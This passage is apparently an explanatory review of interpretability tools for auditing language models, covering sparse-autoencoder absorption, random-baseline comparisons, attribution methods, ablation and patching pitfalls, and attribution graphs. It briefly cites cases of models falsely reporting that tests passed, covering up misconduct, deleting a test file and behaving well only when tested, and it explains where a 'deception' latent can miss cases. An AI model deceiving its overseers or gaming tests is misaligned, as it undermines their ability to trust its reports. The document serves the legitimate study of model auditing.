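They then designed an SAE called SpaDE around both findings. It measures how far an activation is from a set of learned reference points, and lets the number of active latents vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the plane. Its latents were also the best match for single parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for single object classes in DINOv2, an image model.

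These experiments are good evidence that SAE designs are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that SpaDE would find deception in a language model. Its designers chose the test arrangements and built the tool to suit them. Every test also used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be deceptive, polite and about software at once. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is best for all purposes, and they note that it makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts.

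An auditor could run several sparse-autoencoder designs on the same model. If a concept appears with one design but not another, the first may have produced it as an artefact, or the second may have missed it. Agreement between designs is some evidence that the latents are real units, but weaker evidence than it might seem, because all the designs reconstruct the activation as a sum of directions.

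### How training favours a latent with gaps

An SAE can also go wrong even when its designers' assumptions hold, meaning that every feature is a direction and only a few are active at once. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that the pressure to use few latents causes this.

Suppose a broad property occurs in 20% of inputs and a narrow case of it in 5%. The network represents the two with perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, each at strength 1. The narrow case never occurs without the broad property, so 15% of inputs contain f₁ alone and 5% contain f₁ + f₂. An auditor would like one latent for each feature. The average activity is then

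0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25.

But the SAE can rebuild the same activations with less activity if the narrow latent's decoder direction is f₁ + f₂. That latent alone then reconstructs the narrow case, and the broad latent can stay at zero. The average falls to

0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.20.

The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the broad latent detects f₁ − f₂, its value is 1 when only the broad property is present and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are. Reconstruction is perfect with or without this pattern, but the pattern lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours a broad latent that is inactive in a quarter of the cases it is named for. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and prove that the loss falls steadily as the narrow latent takes on more of the broad direction, so training can move towards absorption in small steps.

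Many SAEs require decoder directions to have length 1, which reduces the saving. The narrow latent then needs a value of about 1.41 to rebuild f₁ + f₂, so the average activity is 0.15 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.22, which is still less than 0.25.

If false claims about software tests had their own latent, absorption could explain why the "deception" latent stayed at zero in the invented audit. In that case, the network would have represented the deception as a direction, the SAE would have had a latent for it, and the label would have been right about most of the texts that activate that latent.

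The standard check on labels would barely detect the cases that the broad latent misses. In the example, the latent is inactive on 85% of inputs. The missed cases are 5% of all inputs, so they make up about 6% of the inactive ones. Of 50 random texts that do not activate the latent, about three would contain the property. A reader who applied the label perfectly would therefore get about 97 of the 100 guesses right, even though the latent misses a quarter of the inputs that have the property.

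### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by using a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letters of words, trained a linear probe for each letter, and compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Performance varied widely, but no SAE's latents matched the probes.

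Latent 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent, 1085, was active on variants of "short". Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activation.

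The researchers then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. For "short", zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the SAE had moved the spelling information into the latent for "short", and that the model used it from there.

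"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and some trained for the study on two other models. Larger and sparser SAEs had more of it. The measured rates are probably too low, because the method counts a case only if the broad latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. In simulations where feature strengths varied, the broad latent often stayed faintly active. When both features had strength 1, the broad latent's value was 0.22 instead of 1, and it dropped to zero when the broad feature's strength fell to 0.75.

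Latents in very sparse SAEs were usually right when active but missed many cases, while latents in less sparse SAEs missed fewer but had more false positives. An auditor can weigh missed cases against false positives only when she knows the correct answers, as she does for spelling.

### Whether there is one correct dictionary

A larger dictionary often splits the latents found by a smaller one. If latents were the network's own units, it should leave those latents alone and only add ones the smaller dictionary lacked. A latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because an auditor can find both latents and monitor them together, but it means that the number of "deception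 latents" in a model depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that have no smaller parts. To test completeness, it inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could only replace latents that the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its reconstruction, so they carried information that it had missed.

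This evidence lends some support to Anthropic's suspicion, in the case of the deleted test file, that its SAE was too small to have a latent for graders. It doesn't depend on what the auditors expected to find in that transcript, but it doesn't show that this SAE lacked such a latent.

To see whether latents have smaller parts, Leask trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The latents often broke down into combinations of other latents. Chanin and colleagues describe related work in which a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A network might still use such a compound as a unit, just as people use the concept of a bicycle although bicycles have wheels. But an auditor who finds a latent for "deceiving the user about test results" can't infer that the network uses it as a single unit. The SAE may have combined several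 features because they often occur together, which reduces latent activity, as absorption does.

A more basic check is to train an SAE twice, changing only the random seed that sets its starting values. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this in 2025 and found that the SAEs learned different latents, much as Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed with one another.

The disagreement does not by itself prove that the latents are artefacts. Suppose a network has 1 million features and each SAE learns a random 100,000 of them. Two SAEs would then share only about 10,000 latents, a tenth of each dictionary, even though every latent matched a feature. Amodei's estimate that a small model may contain a billion concepts makes this explanation possible. Either way, a single SAE gives an auditor only one of many possible dictionaries, so she should check whether she reaches the same verdict with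 an SAE trained from a different seed.

In the same year, Thomas Heap and others applied SAEs to transformers whose weights were still random. These networks had learned nothing, yet the SAEs produced interpretable latents. This is plausibly because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so an SAE can find patterns that belong to the text. An SAE trained on a finished model could pick up the same patterns, so a clear label such as "legal terms" is weak evidence that training gave the network a concept of legal terms.

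### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual quality measures can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. They first created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, then checked whether the latents matched the features.

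The measure of reconstruction was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always outputting the average activation. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each input, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. Ordinary TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

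In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The loss causes this bias toward common features, because a feature that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing to the average error. The bias is a problem for auditors because serious misconduct can be very rare, as the cover-ups in the Mythos Preview card were. An SAE may have no latent for such misconduct unless the model uses the same feature in more common situations, such as reading about deception.

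With real activations nobody has a list of the true features. The researchers therefore compared fully trained SAEs with versions that they prevented from learning properly:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when latents activate stay random, while their thresholds and the decoder can change.

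The main test used BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. It measured explained variance, how well the single best latent detected concepts such as a text's sentiment, and how well the SAE could edit facts. For example, an edit should change the model's answer about Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer that people in Paris speak French.

| Version | Explained variance | Detection with one latent | Editing facts |
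|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Label scores were also similar, averaging 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents had labels that scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate these results when they say that the partly random versions match trained SAEs. In that summary, they compare the trained SAE with the best alternative on each measure, but no single alternative matches it on all of them. They repeated the comparison with three seeds, on several layers and models, and with two ways of choosing the random values. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

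The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A random direction starts out almost perpendicular to any given feature, but it can move closer. For example, a direction that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6) without breaking the rule, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at (0, 1). The version's good results might therefore reflect real learning. However, a stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with the feature, and under that limit the editing score fell only slightly, to 0.68, while the detection score fell from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of the performance on these two measures therefore does not depend on a close match between decoder directions and features.

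The measures are part of the reason. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so picking the best one inflates the score of any large dictionary. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores about 0.5. In one test on Llama-3-8B, a frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485 for editing, while the fully trained SAE scored only 0.527.

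The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves. Their findings give auditors little reason to think latents are random. But a clear label or success in an editing test is much weaker evidence that a latent matches a feature than it seemed before anyone tried random directions.

### Comparing SAEs with simpler methods

Researchers have also asked whether SAEs do useful jobs better than tools that take less compute. In one of two large 2025 comparisons reviewed by Peng and colleagues, Subhash Kantamneni and others trained simple classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained some classifiers on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B and others on SAE latents computed from the same activations. The latents did not improve predictions, even with few examples, noisy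 labels or very uneven classes.

The second comparison was AxBench, in which Zhengxuan Wu and others tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Four simpler methods, including a linear classifier on the activations and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. For steering, prompting the model or training it further on examples worked better than increasing a latent's activation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results in March 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority.

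The detection results are not very surprising. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack, and an imperfect reconstruction has lost some of what the activations contain. The results matter for an auditor choosing a tool, but they are weak evidence about whether latents are real. A latent could match a feature exactly and still be a worse detector than a probe trained on labelled examples of the target.

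*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can work as well as SAE latents for explaining a behaviour with a small circuit, meaning a set of connected components that together produce it. Supporters of SAEs often argue that latents make such explanations possible, whereas individual neurons are too numerous and muddled.

Earlier comparisons mostly used "neurons" to mean a block's outputs, which are already mixtures of its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' values before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

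Researchers tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". When they replaced the values of all but about 200 neurons with averages, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. When they replaced only the values of those 200, the preference nearly disappeared.

The same approach worked on a two-step question, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups resembled those that Anthropic had found in a different model with a relative of the SAE. For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' values altered the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, turning down the "Texas" neurons made the model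 name the capitals of other states.

The tasks are narrow, and the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand. Even so, the result removes one argument for treating latents as the network's units, because small circuits are no longer unique to latents. Neurons are also certainly part of the network, and using them introduces no reconstruction error or dependence on an SAE's random seed. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so not every neuron is a feature. An auditor who uses neurons instead of latents avoids the SAE's assumptions but still has to say what each component means, which is a lot of work when a single question about Dallas involves 257 neurons.

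### What latents are good for if they are not canonical

Peng and colleagues argue that the good and bad results for SAEs depend on whether the researcher knew the concept in advance. Detection and steering begin with a known concept, for which other methods work well. SAEs are more useful when researchers do not know what to look for, because SAEs supply a long list of candidates that no one had to think of first.

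Anthropic's researchers studied how a model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active right after that line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the second line. The researchers confirmed this by intervening. Latents also helped researchers find that one language model was better than another at archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would".

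A latent with gaps can still be useful here, because the researcher can check the idea it suggests by other means. For example, if latents suggest that headlines about protests attract more readers, she can count the readers. Peng and colleagues contrast this with detection, where an unreliable latent makes the result unreliable. They suggest using latents in audits, for instance to find out which details in a job application influence a model's decisions.

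This supports Anthropic's use of latents to choose transcripts for people to read. It gives much less support for concluding that a model was not deceptive. Deception is a known concept, so an auditor who relies on a "deception" latent is using an SAE for the kind of task it does worst. She could instead search the whole dictionary for anything suspicious, but finding nothing would mean little if the rare features are missing from the dictionary or hidden in narrower latents.

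Some of these faults may be fixable. SpaDE finds clusters that ReLU and TopK SAEs miss. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct activations with only the first part of their dictionary, are designed to keep broad latents intact and so reduce absorption. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, a Matryoshka SAE found more features of medium frequency than similar designs but missed some of the most common ones, and the share of features it found overall stayed within 7–9%. TopK did far better on the same synthetic data, but on real activations, partly random versions of TopK came about as close to matching the trained version as partly random versions of other designs did to matching theirs. A design that does better in simulation is therefore worth trying, but that improvement is not yet enough reason to trust its latents in an audit.

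Auditors can also run some checks on the model they are auditing. They can retrain the SAE with other seeds, and train partly random versions to see whether the real one does clearly better. For Gemma-2-2B, each of these SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one processor. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions might reveal absorption, as in the example where the broad latent detects f₁ − f₂ but rebuilds f₁. None of these checks requires a theory of how networks in general represent concepts. But they can't measure how much deception a "deception" latent misses, because that requires confirmed cases of deception in the model.

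## Whether attribution methods identify real causes

Auditors often want to know why a model did something, as well as what it represents. Suppose a model falsely reports that its software tests passed while two latents are active, one labelled "deception" and the other "misread log file". Attribution methods score how much each latent contributed to the report, so they could help an auditor decide whether the model lied or made a mistake. Each score compares what the model did with what it would have done under other conditions chosen by the auditor, and her choice can determine which latent scores higher.

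### Four methods and their comparison points

Let f be the output of interest, such as how much more likely the model is to produce "passed" than "failed" as the next word. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the inputs or activations that may have influenced it.

The gradient, ∂f/∂x_j, is the rate at which the output changes when x_j changes very slightly. It compares the actual case with one that is almost identical.

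Integrated gradients starts from a baseline b, which stands for the absence of whatever x contains. It averages the gradient along a straight line from b to x, then multiplies the average by the distance that x_j has moved:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x_j)(b + t(x − b)) dt

The scores for all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(b).

Ablation replaces x_j with some other value r, often zero or an average:

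effect of x_j = f(x) − f(x with x_j set to r)

Activation patching takes the replacement from a second prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" but inserts component k's activation, a_k, from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in":

effect of k = f(Colosseum prompt with a_k from the Eiffel Tower prompt) − f(Colosseum prompt)

If f measures the preference for "Paris" and the effect is large, component k seems to carry information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

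These comparisons can give different answers about the same function. Take f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2:

- The gradient is 0, because the function is flat there.
- Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 1. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1.
- Integrated gradients from a baseline of 1 gives 0, because the function is flat all the way from 1 to 2.

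If x is the strength of the "deception" latent, an auditor could report either that the latent had no influence or that it accounted for the whole output. Both reports would rest on correct calculations, because slightly weakening the latent would not have changed the output but removing it would have. Ablation has the same ambiguity, since setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1 and setting it to 1 leaves the output unchanged.

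The baseline is therefore an assumption about what counts as normal or neutral. For images, researchers often use a black picture. A black pixel then has x_j − b_j = 0 and always scores zero, even if the model's classification of a black cat depended on it. A latent is inactive most of the time, so zero is a more natural baseline for it, but zero is arbitrary for an ordinary activation.

Removing one component at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose f = max(a, b) and a = b = 1, so the output is 1. Setting either a or b to 0 changes nothing because the other is still 1, so an auditor who ablates each component separately would find no cause. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

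SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, instead averages the effect of adding a component over different sets of the other components. Adding component a raises the output by 1 if b is absent but has no effect if b is present, so a scores 1/2, and so does b. This divides the credit sensibly, but f = (a + b)/2 would produce the same scores, even though its full output requires both components rather than either one.

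Language models contain backup components, which are normally dormant but take over when researchers ablate another component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work on them by Thomas McGrath and others. If ablating the "deception" latent leaves the false report unchanged, the model may still have been using that latent. Ablating latents in pairs would catch simple cases, but 1,000 latents form 499,500 pairs.

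### Saliency maps and null tests

Attribution methods for image classifiers often produce saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels with the highest scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and others tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. According to a summary by Makelov and colleagues, one class of methods popular at the time was insensitive to whether the network had been trained at all. If a network labels a photograph "dog", such a map can still highlight the dog and look like evidence that the network used it, because the dog's outline is in the photograph whatever the network has learned.

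Chadwick used the same logic when he caught Pettersson's assistants reporting flashes that no particle could have caused.

Later researchers applied the idea more widely. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes guidelines for checking interpretability studies. One is to run a method on random models, scrambled labels or shuffled weights and verify that its results get worse. Korznikov and colleagues ran a check of this kind when they compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. A method that fails the check isn't measuring what the network learned, but a method that responds to what the network learned may still give wrong scores.

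### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Integrated gradients and SHAP have attractive mathematical properties, but these properties do not make their scores a reliable guide to what happens when an input changes. Suppose an input has the value 2, and the auditor wants to know whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the output. The model might be either of these:

f₁(x) = max(0, x − 1)

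f₂(x) = min(x, 3 − x)

The functions f₁ and f₂ are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so integrated gradients gives a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 2, f₁ is rising and f₂ is falling, so an auditor can't tell from the score which way the output would move if x increased slightly.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour, under four conditions:

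- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model merely adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would have got alone.
- **A distant baseline:** the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the auditor is asking about.
- **A rich class of models:** the model could combine the behaviour in question near x with a wide range of piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

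Suppose the auditor uses the score to decide between two hypotheses about local behaviour. Her specificity is the lowest probability of deciding correctly over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and her sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the worst-case score is no better than chance.

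The theorem allows scores to be informative for some networks. The methods work on linear models, and training might produce only networks for which the scores are reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and compared the scores with how the output changed when they varied one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two similar methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The networks were small, so these results are only suggestive evidence about language models.

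An auditor can still get the right answer in some ways that the theorem allows. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. For a larger change, she can make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a classifier that might rely on ten pixels of a watermark. If the auditor knows a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect such reliance more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. But the number of runs this brute-force approach needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

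The theorem is also relevant to scores for latents, since an auditor can treat the activations at one layer as inputs to the rest of the network. It is a reason not to predict the result of an intervention from a score, but it does not cast doubt on interventions themselves.

Correlated inputs also make attribution difficult. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions when some inputs are correlated, but it also gives a positive result for scores that treat correlated inputs as a group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. That proof relies on equally good models ranking the same inputs differently, so the result seems less of a problem for an auditor examining one finished network.

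### How the type of ablation changes the result

Interventions need a comparison point too. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by leaving its components alone, replacing everything else, and checking whether the model still does the task. In symbols,

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã) for every activation a outside C),

where M is the full model, C is the circuit and ã is the replacement value. They call the similarity between F and M the circuit's faithfulness, although it compares only outputs, not the way the two produce them.

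Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this score depends heavily on the details of the method. Their main example is a circuit in GPT-2 that Kevin Wang and others had identified. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that the circuit keeps:

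100 × [F(Mary) − F(John)] / [M(Mary) − M(John)]

Wang and others reported that their circuit retained 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. They had replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages over sentences that mention three different people, so that no name is repeated. Miller and colleagues varied how these replacements were made. Replacing the values on individual connections, instead of whole outputs, raised the score substantially. In the version closest to Wang's hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Making replacements at every token position lowered the score, and some methods gave results below zero.

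Even the order of averaging affects how closely a circuit appears to match the full model. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives an average of (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%. On real prompts the percentages varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

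The choice of replacement value is harder to settle, because it changes what the researcher removes. Setting an activation to zero removes all the information in it, while using an average or an activation from another prompt removes only what varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues show the consequence in a tiny transformer built directly from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers set its value to zero, which destroys the positions, but not if they replace it with the value from another input, which changes nothing.

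An earlier study used zero ablation to define the correct circuit, and concluded that three automatic methods for finding circuits made mistakes. But the methods relied on activations from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues also used activations from other prompts to define the correct circuit, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three found the circuit perfectly.

This could easily mislead an auditor. Suppose she wants to know why a model behaves well in tests, and replaces a component's activations with their average over many test scenarios. If the component represents every scenario as a probable test, the average will preserve that information and she will not see its effect. She could average over real sessions instead, but these also differ from tests in length, subject and tone, so she would be changing the model's information about those as well.

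Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. Lan and colleagues add that an unsuitable second prompt can push activations into states the model doesn't normally reach, and that measuring probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them can change which component appears most important. The interventions still had the effects that researchers measured, but it is a mistake to report an effect as the cause of a behaviour without stating the comparison.

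### When a patch creates the effect it measures

Patching can also mislead when researchers replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. For activations act_A and act_B from two prompts, and a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

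Patching from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units and leaves out the third, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. A researcher would conclude that the network stores x along this direction, although the patch never touched the third unit, which normally carries x to the output. The output changed because the difference in the disconnected first unit pushed the dormant second unit to a value it never has in normal use.

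Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the two-name task. They looked for a direction the model uses to track which name came first. They searched once in an MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and once in the residual stream, the running total of earlier layers' outputs that later layers take as input. Each time, they chose the direction whose patch changed the output most in the intended way.

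| What they patched | Fall in the preference for the right name | Cases where the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

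Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, yet patching one direction within it nearly halved the preference. If the model really uses a direction, removing the part of it that can't affect the output should barely change the effect of patching. Most of the effect disappeared for the MLP direction but remained for the residual-stream direction, so Makelov and colleagues regard the latter as a real success.

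Some of the researchers who developed the search method disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the technical definition, so the test may reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the original paper with advancing the field.

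Makelov and colleagues had already conceded a similar point about the network with three units. Choosing different axes for its hidden values makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries x, and neither choice of axes is more correct. But they argue that in a real transformer, such a change of axes would have to mix activations from different components.

The MLP result could also arise if the block contains two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because their results suggest that such a pair would have to exist in every MLP block between two components that communicate. They may be right, but this is a judgement about how networks in general are organised. An auditor can remove the disconnected part of a direction using only her own model's weights, but she may need a general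 claim about networks to interpret the effect.

### Graphs built on a replacement model

Attribution graphs are meant to show how one step leads to the next on a single prompt, which single scores and patches don't show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them by replacing the MLP blocks, whose neurons are hard to interpret, with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. The transcoder reads the input to each MLP block and uses a few active latents to predict the outputs of that block and later ones. The rest of the network, including the attention steps that move information between tokens, stays the same.

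They tested this replacement model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For a small 18-layer model, the largest transcoder led to the same next token in half the cases. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong:

MLP output = latent 1's value × its direction + latent 2's value × its direction + … + error

They also copy the attention patterns from the original's run and hold them fixed. These patterns determine how much each token draws on every other token. With these changes, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error term makes up for any mistake, however large.

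The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. The arrow from latent s to latent t has weight a_s × w, where a_s is the value of s and w is the strength of the connection between them. Errors have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the graph can't show where they come from.

A graph can be exact on one prompt and still wrong about causes. Suppose an original block computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x), but the transcoder has learned x/4. At x = 2 the original gives 1 and the transcoder gives 0.5, so an error term of 0.5 makes the total exact. If x then changes to 0 while the error stays fixed, the original falls to 0 but the replacement falls only to 0.5. The graph at x = 2 therefore attributes only half of the output to x, although all of it depended on x in the original block.

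Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a replacement may get the same result as the original network by a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. For a graph to describe the original network, its latents must affect one another as the corresponding parts of the original do. Several other conditions matter, and Ameisen and colleagues give cases where each one failed.

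| Condition | Case where it failed |
|---|---|
| Errors carry little that matters | A prompt asked for malware in scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal. |
| The important step isn't in how attention patterns form | Asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose "(B) 1945". The graph showed it copying the right letter but not how it knew which answer was right. |
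| Inactive latents don't matter | Names the model knows suppress its "can't answer" latents. The graph leaves them out because they are inactive, even when their silence explains the answer. |
| The labels are right | The researchers took a latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to stand for any sum that ends in 5. |

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly claims only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took.

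### Tests of the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing latents' directions in the original network. When they ablated one latent and measured the effect on another, the strength of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted.

They also made the same changes in the replacement and the original and compared the results. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the sizes of the effects. Their case studies used fairly lenient tests, in which they usually changed several latents together and reported results for the layer where the change had the largest effect. They think the graphs may be accurate at a very coarse level.

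Researchers also report how much of a graph consists of errors. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence from prompt to output that passes only through latents. One graph in *Circuit Tracing* scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because the share lost to errors compounds at each step. If errors supply 20% of the input at every node, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence over two steps avoids them. Researchers then remove the less influential nodes to make the graph readable, which lowers completeness further.

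More recent scores are higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for training these transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Errors therefore account for little of these graphs, but the latents may still be connected differently from the parts of the original network.

Attribution graphs built with cross-layer transcoders may misidentify causes. Suppose that in the original network A activates B in one layer, and B activates C in the next. If the three always occur together, a cross-layer latent for A can write the outputs of both B and C directly. This requires fewer active latents, which training favors. The graph would then show arrows from A to B and from A to C, but none from B to C. An auditor who relied on it would expect C to stay active after B was removed, but in the original network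 it would not.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed at ICML in 2026, demonstrated this kind of failure in a small logical network with a known circuit. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour. Evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar in a prompt about capitals, where latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The reinforcement was visible when they trained a separate transcoder for each layer, but not when they used the cross-layer version.

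Other researchers have run replacement models without any error terms. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders replaced all 32 MLP blocks they had been trained on in the image generator FLUX.1. The pictures kept their overall composition and style but lost fine detail. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but got worse when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image. These tests are harder to pass than one in which the error term guarantees the output. But they compare only outputs, so a replacement that works by a different mechanism could still pass.

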